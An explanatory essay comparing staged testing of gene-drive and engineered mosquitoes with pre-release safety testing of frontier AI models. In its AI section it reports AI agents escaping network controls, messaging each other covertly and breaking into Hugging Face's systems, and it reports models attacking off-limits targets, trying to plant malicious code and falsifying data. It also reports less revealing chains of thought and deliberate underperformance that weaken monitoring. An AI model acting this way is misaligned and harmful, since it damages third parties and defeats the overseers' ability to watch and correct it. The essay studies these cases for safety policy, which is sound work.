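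Those cages were small, and each generation lived separately. Hammond and colleagues (2021) moved the same drive to large indoor cages where mosquitoes of different ages lived together and had room for more natural mating and feeding. They introduced the drive into four cages at two starting frequencies and kept two more cages without it. All four populations with the drive died out within a year, and the researchers found no sign that the mosquitoes were evolving resistance.

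These experiments are good evidence that the drive works in *Anopheles gambiae* and can eliminate a confined population, but much weaker evidence about resistance. A population of 600 produces only about 6,000 mosquitoes in ten generations. By the rule of three, a mutation that defeats the drive could occur in one mosquito in 2,000 and still plausibly go unseen. A single village can have many times more than 6,000 mosquitoes. The experiments also began with the drive common, so they did not test whether it could establish itself from a few carriers.

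Other effects need more space or a wider range of species than any cage can provide. *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025) describes one, known as chasing. A drive wipes out mosquitoes in one area, unmodified ones move in, and the drive follows them, so the species may survive indefinitely in a shifting patchwork. Wild mosquitoes are also more genetically varied than laboratory strains. Some interbreed with closely related species, which could then acquire the drive, and some travel hundreds of kilometres on the wind.

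Laboratory work can still reveal faults in a drive's design. Several drives expected to spread by copying themselves turned out to work partly, and in some studies entirely, by reducing the inheritance of the rival chromosome. Both mechanisms can produce the same high share of offspring that carry the drive. But if the second also reduces the total number of offspring, the drive will spread more slowly than the formula predicts. Developers therefore need to measure the number of offspring as well as the share that carry the drive.

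### Models and the first field trials

Developers have to use mathematical models for much of what cage tests leave out. Models can simulate years of spread across a region and show which unknowns affect the result most, such as how far mosquitoes travel or how they survive the dry season. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity notes that most models so far have dealt with whether a gene drive will spread and work, and few with what it would do to other species. Until someone releases a gene-drive mosquito, modellers can check their forecasts only against cage tests and releases of other insects.

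In 2024 a group of researchers, including three leading developers of malaria gene drives, published a plan for the first field trials. Connolly and Lwetoijera, two members of the group, explain that a drive must first become more common and spread, then reduce either the number of mosquitoes or their ability to carry malaria, and finally reduce malaria in people. The first trial could test only whether the drive spreads, at one or two sites. It would not need comparison villages, because no wild mosquito carries the drive beforehand.

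To measure the effect on malaria, researchers would need a large trial comparing villages randomly chosen to receive the gene drive with villages left without it. But by the time they run that trial, the drive released in the pilot might already have reached the comparison villages. Connolly and Lwetoijera therefore advise researchers to plan the large trial first, then design the pilot to collect the information the large trial requires, such as how fast the drive spreads.

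In the group's example, the gene drive is expected to spread 20 kilometres a year, the trial lasts two years, and 35 kilometres separate the release zone from the comparison sites. At that speed the drive would reach the comparison sites in 21 months, three months before the trial ends. One mosquito carried by the wind could bring it there much sooner. The group suggests adding monitoring sites if the drive turns up somewhere unexpected, and using models to set the distances and interpret any spillover.

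It also proposes seeking conditional approval for the whole programme at the outset, with each stage allowed to begin only if the previous one succeeded. This would save time and make the criteria clear in advance. But if the first stage failed, regulators could cancel only the later releases, and the drive from the first might still be spreading. Cancelling the later releases would slow the drive's arrival in new places but might not prevent it.

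### Designs that keep a small release small

Developers can restore the link between the size of a release and the size of its effects by changing the modification itself.

| Design | After a small release | What developers give up |
|---|---|---|
| No drive | The gene fades away | Lasting protection without repeated releases |
| Split or daisy drive | The drive spreads for a time, then fades as its parts separate | Permanence, and some certainty about how far it will go |
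| High-threshold drive | The gene fades unless carriers exceed a set share of the population | Small, cheap releases and natural spread to remote places |
| Drive aimed at a local gene variant | The drive spreads only among mosquitoes that have the variant | Use wherever that variant is missing |

One design without a gene drive uses a gene that kills daughters that inherit it but leaves sons healthy. Only sons can pass it on, so about half the copies disappear in each generation. After ten generations about a thousandth remain, while the drive in the earlier example would have multiplied 85-fold. The protection fades as the gene disappears, so a programme would have to keep breeding and releasing mosquitoes for as long as malaria remained a threat.

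A split drive puts the cutting enzyme and the molecule that guides it at different places in the genome. Copying happens only in mosquitoes that inherit both, and ordinary inheritance gradually separates them. A daisy drive extends this into a chain in which each part helps the next spread. WHO notes that the range of a daisy drive depends on the number of parts, how much it harms its carriers and how many mosquitoes migrate. A drive designed to be temporary could still cover a large area before it fades if the chain is long enough.

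High-threshold drives often rely on underdominance, in which the offspring of modified and wild mosquitoes do worse than either parent type. The rarer type mates mostly with the other, so more of its offspring are these weaker hybrids and it declines. WHO puts the threshold for such drives at 25% or more of the population. In a village with 100,000 mosquitoes, a developer would need to release over 33,000 for a quarter of the new total to be modified, assuming that they survive and mate as well as wild ones. A release of 1,000 would make up about 1% of the total and should die out, but it would be too small to show what happens above the threshold.

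The threshold also depends on how well carriers survive and reproduce outdoors, and could be lower than the developer calculated if they do better there than they did in cages. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity warns that designs meant to be self-limiting or to have a high threshold may not behave that way in the wild. A developer should therefore start with a release far below the calculated threshold and confirm that the gene disappears before releasing more.

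Any of these designs could also serve as a rehearsal for a self-sustaining drive. A non-driving version made from nearly the same parts can show whether the added genes work outdoors or harm animals that eat the mosquitoes, and it gives local regulators experience with an easier case. In 2018 James and colleagues knew of no modelling evidence that self-limiting designs could appreciably reduce malaria across sub-Saharan Africa. They also warned that a rehearsal could be expensive and delay a useful product. The evidence from a rehearsal is also incomplete, because the genes are present for a shorter time and in fewer places. Even after a successful rehearsal, the developer still has to release a product whose errors, unlike those of the earlier version, can spread beyond the local area.

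Some researchers hope to keep the self-sustaining drive and add a way to recall it. By 2021, when WHO revised its guidance, they had disabled or removed homing drives in laboratory fruit flies and used a chemical to control how strongly a drive was inherited. But nobody had shown that these methods would work in wild mosquitoes. A genetic remedy would also have to spread as widely as the drive it was meant to stop, so it would need its own safety tests before anyone released the original drive.

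### The dispute over confinement

The Convention's 2025 guidance is voluntary. It came from an expert group with members on both sides of the argument over gene drives, including Connolly, who works on Target Malaria, and representatives of organisations that have criticised the technology, such as the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility. The Cartagena Protocol's member countries welcomed the text in October 2024.

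One approach is for assessors to set out each way a release could cause harm as a chain of steps, then look for evidence on each step. For example, bats might eat modified mosquitoes, be poisoned by them, and then decline in number. Researchers can test the second step by feeding large amounts of the new proteins to a similar animal. If even this worst case does no damage, the rest of the chain is very unlikely, and researchers don't need to repeat the test outdoors.

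Contained tests work well for poisons, because a laboratory can expose an animal to higher doses than it would meet in the wild. They are less useful for harms that appear only after a gene drive has changed a whole population. If one species of malaria mosquito disappears, another may take its place and spread disease, as has happened after some insecticide campaigns. Those campaigns provide useful evidence about what follows a fall in mosquito numbers, but not about how a drive might evolve over many generations.

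Critics of gene drives argue that a self-sustaining drive could spread out of control and that nobody has a way to recall it. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity reports that some scientists and campaign groups therefore want the precautionary approach applied strictly, including to field tests. The Cartagena Protocol allows but does not require a country to refuse a modified organism when evidence of harm is incomplete.

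Critics are right that nobody can guarantee a gene drive will stay confined, and WHO acknowledges this. If the drive can spread from low numbers, releasing it on an island therefore requires nearly as strong a case as releasing it across the region. That is a reason to do much more testing in containment and to use a self-limiting version first, but not to rule out release forever, because malaria is still killing people.

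Drives also differ in how much harm the worst error could do. One that suppresses *Anopheles gambiae* can spread only through mosquitoes that interbreed with it, all of them in Africa, and models suggest that it would probably not eliminate even that species. A full-scale release would still cover an entire continent, but the damage would have some limit. A drive that makes mosquitoes resist malaria leaves the insects in place and puts pressure on the parasite to adapt. One concern in the 2025 guidance is that this could make the parasite more dangerous. If it did, infected people could carry the new strain far beyond the mosquito's range, and tests on caged mosquitoes alone would be poor evidence of how ill the strain makes people.

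A drive may also cross borders before the neighbouring countries have finished their own assessments. The 2025 guidance leaves open whether an assessment should follow only the host country's environmental goals or those of every country the drive might reach. West African governments could start a shared review from NEPAD's *Guidelines for Risk Analysis for the Testing and Deployment* of modified mosquitoes. The neighbours would need to take part before the first open release of a low-threshold drive.

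## Tests of AI models before release

An AI developer can test a model on its own computers before customers use it, much as a laboratory tests a modified mosquito in cages. Since 2023 many developers have organised these tests around capability thresholds, so that a dangerous result triggers steps the company has already promised. In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time, to GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test.

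### How a threshold works as a gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with threat models, which are accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition limits tracking to the harms that are hardest to manage by trial and error, and excludes harm that builds up slowly and can be reversed, however large it might become.

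Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping people with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity.
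- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI then evaluates the model, starting with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can follow up with slower investigations. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds and give it the best tools they have, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it.

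The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

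A second report then lists the ways the model could still cause severe harm and describes how well the safeguards block each one. The committee can recommend release, request more tests, or ask for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's senior leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. This makes some sense, because withholding a capability that is already available elsewhere prevents little harm. But it also lets the least careful developer influence how careful the others are.

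### What the developers have promised

The counts below come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), which compares the published policies of twelve companies. It was produced by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---:|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
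| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Set times for testing | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had every element. The gaps at other companies matter because the elements depend on one another. A threshold gives little protection if the tests are too weak to show that a model has crossed it, and a promise to halt release does not prevent harm during development.

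The thresholds also differ in what they measure. OpenAI compares a model's help in making biological weapons with what people could do using the tools of 2021, so the standard stays fixed as other AI models improve. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. On a plain reading, a Meta model could fall below that threshold because a competitor's model was already as dangerous. Magic and xAI rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft uses descriptions of low, medium, high and critical risk. Benchmarks leave less room for argument, but they become useless once every new model gets nearly full marks.

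Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons, but only six cover AI that automates AI research.

METR's survey is already out of date for Anthropic, which replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped its earlier commitment to pause. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company admitted that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. The policies are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.

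### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was already tightening security and pausing some work, although it had not established that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. Under this rule, a developer that cannot rule out dangerous capabilities has to hold the model back until it finds evidence of safety.

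Taken literally, the rule would hold back every model, because no test can reduce the chance of danger to zero. In practice the developer has to choose how much doubt is too much. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of a missed danger and F the cost of a false alarm, holding the model is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F/(F + M)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should hold back any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

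A hypothetical test illustrates the downside of this caution. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. Dangerous models score 70 on average and safe ones 50, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Hold models that score above | Dangerous models released, out of 10 | Safe models held, out of 90 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.2 | 45 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 70 | 5 | 2 |

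A developer who waits for strong evidence of danger might hold only models that score above 70, and would then release half the dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold to 50 catches nearly all the dangerous models but also holds half the safe ones. The change prevents 4.8 missed dangers and adds 43 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed danger does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet if a missed danger could kill thousands of people and a false alarm delays release by a few weeks, but harder to meet if a hold lasts for years. The lower threshold therefore works best for temporary holds, while experts run tests that separate safe models from dangerous ones more clearly.

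OpenAI is similarly cautious when it scores biology tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document released with the model, Astra correctly answered 63% of a set of questions on practical laboratory knowledge, below the warning level of 80%. But Astra had refused many of the questions. OpenAI could not tell how many of those the model would have got right, so it counted them all as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology, while noting that laboratory studies with people might later change that conclusion.

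### Tests that did harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

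The agents were looking for ways to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages, so one agent's discovery could help the rest. Limiting what each agent could do alone therefore gave less protection than OpenAI had expected.

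OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier. One of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing, but the agents soon found others. The company did not link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July.

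Also in July, AI models acted outside the permitted scope of a routine assessment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reported that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 such actions across 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the developer it approached refused the code and that the institute found no resulting harm.

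The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so they had not escaped from anything. The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising". The institute could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

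Simple mistakes caused other incidents. Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models were told during an outside partner's test that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked a third party's system after a similar error by a testing company, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

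In the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases, the testers had reduced or removed the safeguards that the companies put on released models. Testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But running a model without its full safeguards is more dangerous than ordinary use. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

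Containment that is good enough for one model may also fail with the next. OpenAI built 22 test targets inspired by the kinds of software its internal systems use. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one of them, and Astra broke into ten. OpenAI notes that further layers of protection surround such software. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem when reactors outgrew their containment buildings, but AI developers may have only months between generations.

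The damage in July was limited, and OpenAI could stop the runs and lock away the weights of the model mainly responsible. Neither step would have helped if an agent had released a self-spreading program, so even a small test that carries this risk is safe only if containment holds.

### Astra from first finding to release

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never paused AI development over safety before. On 7 August, OpenAI also announced a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model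 specifically because of its hacking ability.

By 18 August some of the work had resumed under stricter controls, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a system that monitored Astra whenever it used tools. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

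OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false. On 27 June, staff had let a suspicious test continue. The new rule makes pausing the default, which will interrupt some harmless work.

It is debatable whether OpenAI carried out the halt its framework required. The phrase "halt further development" suggests a complete stop, but OpenAI continued any work that met its new security rules. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that the halt applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it had not published those safeguards in advance. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and on 18 August 2026 it still listed that update as future work. OpenAI therefore set much of the standard for continuing development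 after Astra already had to meet it.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. Four days later, it stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had previously found that it could not rule this out.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but this was weak evidence because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to use the assigned flaw and succeeded with a different one that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

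The strongest evidence came from testing Astra on a widely used browser and a well-protected operating system. Experts supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

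Results from Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for hacking ability, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The first condition for the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's published expert tests covered a browser and an operating system. Given the remaining doubt, OpenAI seems to have chosen caution.

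OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September because it judged the safeguards sufficient, even though the model was more dangerous than its predecessors. The public version blocks most advanced hacking work. A small group of testers got fuller access before a wider group of vetted defenders. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. These small false alarms continue after the hold on the model has ended.

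### What got better and what got worse

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra stays within limits more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol and is harder to trick into giving dangerous help, but is also harder to monitor. The system card gives the figures.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused hacking requests designed to get round its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
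| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed instructions to alter its written reasoning, at similar lengths | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Showed awareness of being tested in the simulated coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The first three rows are improvements, but the last two make them harder to interpret. A model like Astra writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI's monitors check this text for signs of bad intent. Astra's reasoning is shorter, sometimes nearly empty, and more often leaves out incriminating details. Astra could also do badly on a test without getting caught when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, which limits what it could conceal.

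The fall from 73 serious flags to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags are independent, the counts are compatible with a true reduction of about 30% to 69%. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in these tasks by judging the chain of thought. A model whose chain of thought reveals less could receive fewer flags without behaving better, so the real improvement may be smaller than it looks.

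OpenAI also compared the two models on only the tasks in which neither showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is useful, but it misses any cases in which a model suspected a test without writing that down.

### What the tests can and cannot show

A successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry it out, at least under those conditions, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better tools, more time or further training might have led to success. OpenAI therefore treats its capability results as a lower bound on what a model can do. This matters most for open weights, because outsiders can keep improving the model, so OpenAI's framework suggests giving a model extra training during the tests if the company plans to publish its weights.

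The warning levels are also partly guesswork. Astra scored below OpenAI's warning level on all four biology tests for Critical ability. In one test, it had to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, and it scored 0.53 against a level of 0.60. OpenAI said the levels for the other three were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also stopped using an older test, partly because early versions of the model had used a file setting to determine how many correct answers each question had.

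Tests of how a model tends to behave depend even more on the setting. Astra never attacked the off-limits system in OpenAI's own test. The UK AI Security Institute tested it in a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A developer who had seen only OpenAI's result might have expected no attacks.

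The institute simulated every system in that exercise so that it could not cause real harm. This was sensible after its experience in July, but it made the test less realistic. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes spotted errors in it. The institute does not yet know whether Astra would do the same things to real targets. Mosquito researchers also give up some realism for safety when they choose an indoor cage over an outdoor one, but unlike AI models, mosquitoes cannot suspect an experiment and change their behaviour because of it.

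Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra could think, it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to clarify that an absence of failures in its tests did not show that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

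### How far developers grade themselves

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, built many of the tests, made the findings and decided to release Astra. It published only a summary of its report on the safeguards, because some details could help attackers. Outside groups tested Astra's hacking ability, biological knowledge, behaviour and resistance to misuse, but OpenAI's framework gives none of them the power to block a release. Government testing before release was largely voluntary.

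A company that grades its own models does not always reach the answer it would prefer. OpenAI declared its model Critical on evidence that another developer might have called inconclusive, and it disclosed the fall in monitorability. But it had a strong commercial interest in releasing Astra, and outsiders could not check its full case for release. An independent assessor would be most useful on the points with the weakest evidence, such as the judgement that better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring.

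The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a developer can limit an outside review without altering its conclusions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what the report notes. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the messages a team noticed in May and the alert that staff set aside on 27 June.

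METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. That would require much deeper access than a few days with a finished model, but it could help a developer learn whether the next model is likely to do the same before testing it with the safeguards off.

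## Field releases of engineered organisms

Some questions can be answered only outdoors, such as whether an engineered insect can compete with wild ones for mates, or how far a modified plant's pollen will travel. Developers have released engineered organisms to answer such questions since the 1980s. Most of these trials had local effects, and developers used the results of each to plan the next. But in Oregon and South Australia, organisms got past the barriers around small trials and established themselves far outside the trial sites.

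### Ice-minus and the step-by-step rule

The bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* makes a protein that helps ice form on leaves. In the early 1980s two plant pathologists at the University of California, Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, deleted the gene for it. They hoped these "ice-minus" bacteria would crowd out the ordinary kind and protect crops from frost. The NIH approved a field test in 1983, but campaigners sued, and a federal judge stopped the test in 1984 because the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects.

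The first spraying took place in April 1987 on a small strawberry plot in Brentwood, California, and a second followed a few days later on potatoes at Tulelake. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, had approved both. Staff wore protective suits and checked the surroundings for stray bacteria. The treated plants suffered less frost damage and few of the bacteria turned up beyond the plots, but no company ever sold the engineered strain.

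Bacteria without the ice gene already existed in nature, which was a better reason to expect little harm than the small size of the plot. Bacteria multiply, so an error on a small plot could still have had large effects.

European law later made this kind of caution a general rule. Directive 2001/18/EC requires developers of modified organisms to proceed "step by step", reducing containment and increasing the scale of release only if their evaluation of the earlier steps shows that the next one is safe enough. According to the directive's preamble, living organisms can reproduce and cross borders even after a small experimental release, and the effects "may be irreversible". The rule therefore depends on developers being able to evaluate each step before the organism spreads further on its own.

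### Engineered mosquitoes in the Cayman Islands and Brazil

Oxitec, a company founded by University of Oxford scientists, engineered OX513A, a strain of *Aedes aegypti*, the main mosquito that spreads dengue. Nearly all the strain's offspring die before adulthood unless they receive the antibiotic tetracycline, which workers supply in the factory before releasing the males, which do not bite. In 2010 Oxitec and the local mosquito control unit released about 3.3 million males on Grand Cayman, and the wild population in the target area fell by about 80%. The Cayman Islands government later paid for larger releases but ended them in 2018 after officials questioned the results.

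In Juazeiro, a city in north-eastern Brazil, the company and its partners used a small release to plan a larger one, as Carvalho, McKemey and colleagues (2015) describe in *Suppression of a Field Population of Aedes aegypti in Brazil*. For six weeks in 2011 they released a total of 185,000 males over 11 hectares. Mechanical sorting let through only about one female for every 4,300 males. The researchers then hatched eggs from traps and looked for a fluorescent marker, which showed that a larva had an engineered father. This let them estimate C, the mating success of an engineered male relative to a wild one:

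C = [P/(1 − P)] × (W/O)

P is the share of larvae with an engineered father, and O/W is the number of engineered males per wild male. In Juazeiro, P was 10.2% and O/W was 3.7, so C was about 0.031, meaning that engineered males were about 3% as successful at mating as wild males. In large cages, they had mated as successfully as unmodified males. The true figure for Juazeiro may be somewhat higher, because some females had probably mated before they flew into the area.

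To father half the larvae, engineered males would have to outnumber wild ones by 1/0.031, or about 32 to 1. That required raising releases almost ninefold, to about 25,000 males per hectare each week. When releases reached about 28,600 per hectare, engineered males fathered 43% of the larvae, fairly close to the forecast. The team could not breed enough males to keep that share at 50% across the whole site, so it halved the treated area. The estimated wild adult population there fell by 95%, from 418 per hectare to 20, while egg traps showed a fall of about 80% relative to an untreated area.

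Carvalho and colleagues used a model to estimate that the mosquito population had fallen well below the level needed for a dengue epidemic, but the trial did not measure dengue.

In April 2014 Brazil's biosafety commission judged a strain of engineered mosquito safe. This made Brazil the first country to approve the unrestricted release of an engineered mosquito, according to *Use of transgenic Aedes aegypti in Brazil*.

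Oxitec's second strain, OX5034, kills only female offspring, so the factory no longer has to sort the sexes, and surviving males can pass the gene on for a few generations. From May 2018 to April 2019, the company tested two doses in four neighbourhoods of about a hectare each in the Brazilian city of Indaiatuba. The results below, from *New self-sexing Aedes aegypti strain eliminates barriers*, show the fall in wild larvae relative to an untreated neighbourhood.

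| Neighbourhood | Target number of males per resident per week | Best four-week result | Average in the high season |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CECAP | 500 | 96% | 78% |
| Morada do Sol | 500 | 90% | 81% |
| Jardim Itamaracá | 100 | 91% | 72% |
| Jardim Moacyr Arruda | 100 | 88% | 81% |

Releasing five times as many males made no clear difference, so a full programme could use the lower dose and cost much less. But the trial had only two neighbourhoods at each dose and might have missed a modest benefit.

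Researchers also collected eggs from the traps, hatched them without tetracycline, and raised 4,193 adults that carried the gene, all of them male. If daughters had survived as often as sons, there would have been about as many females as males. By the rule of three, a daughter's chance of surviving was at most about 0.07% of a son's. The larvae grew in clean laboratory water, so this result does not rule out female survival in water with enough tetracycline.

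Brazil's regulator has since approved OX5034 for release anywhere in the country. This case is the best argument for many small trials, because the first releases put few people at risk, revealed a weakness that had not appeared in cages, and gave the developers data for planning the next stage.

The benefits are also local, however. Suppression is usually incomplete, and mosquitoes from untreated areas move back in, so programmes have to keep releasing males, as *Antiviral Effectors and Gene Drive Strategies for Mosquito Population Suppression or Replacement* points out.

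### The dispute over persisting genes

After releases ended in Indaiatuba, the researchers stopped finding the added gene within 13 weeks in three neighbourhoods and 24 weeks in the fourth. They kept looking until week 48. In laboratory cages, the gene's frequency fell by about half in each generation, as expected, and it disappeared after seven generations on average.

The rest of a released mosquito's DNA may last longer. From 2013 to 2015 Oxitec's partners released about 450,000 males of the first strain each week in Jacobina, another Brazilian city. In 2019 Benjamin Evans, Jeffrey Powell and colleagues reported that between 10% and 60% of the mosquitoes they sampled there carried some DNA from the released strain. The figure depended on the sample and on how strictly they defined a match. A few per cent of the strain's offspring survive even without tetracycline, and some had evidently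 bred.

Oxitec objected to the paper, and the journal later published an expression of concern about some of its claims, including the suggestion that interbreeding might have made the local mosquitoes hardier. The transferred DNA was ordinary mosquito DNA, not the lethal gene, and nobody has shown that it did any harm. But monitoring based on the fluorescent marker would have missed it, because the marker reveals only the added gene.

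*New self-sexing Aedes aegypti strain eliminates barriers* presents the same kind of mixing as an advantage. Sons of the second strain survive and breed, so they could spread genes that make wild mosquitoes easier to kill with insecticide. This effect could outlast the releases, whether or not it is desirable. The term "self-limiting" therefore describes the lethal gene better than the other genes that released mosquitoes pass on.

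### Permits in Florida

In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a trial of the first strain at Key Haven, in the Florida Keys. Residents voted against the trial that November, although the county as a whole voted in favour, and Oxitec never carried it out. EPA later took over regulation and in May 2020 permitted trials of the second strain in Florida and Texas. EPA required weekly sampling to confirm that the gene was disappearing, and could cancel the permit at any time.

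Releases in the Keys began in April 2021. A year later, Oxitec reported that it had released nearly 5 million males over seven months, that no daughters with the gene had reached adulthood, and that the gene had disappeared within about three months. These first results did not show whether the wild population had fallen. In March 2022 EPA extended and expanded the trials (*Following Review of Available Data and Public Comments*, 2022). EPA had been considering releases on up to 84,600 acres in California, but Oxitec withdrew its application to the state, according to NationofChange, a campaigning news site.

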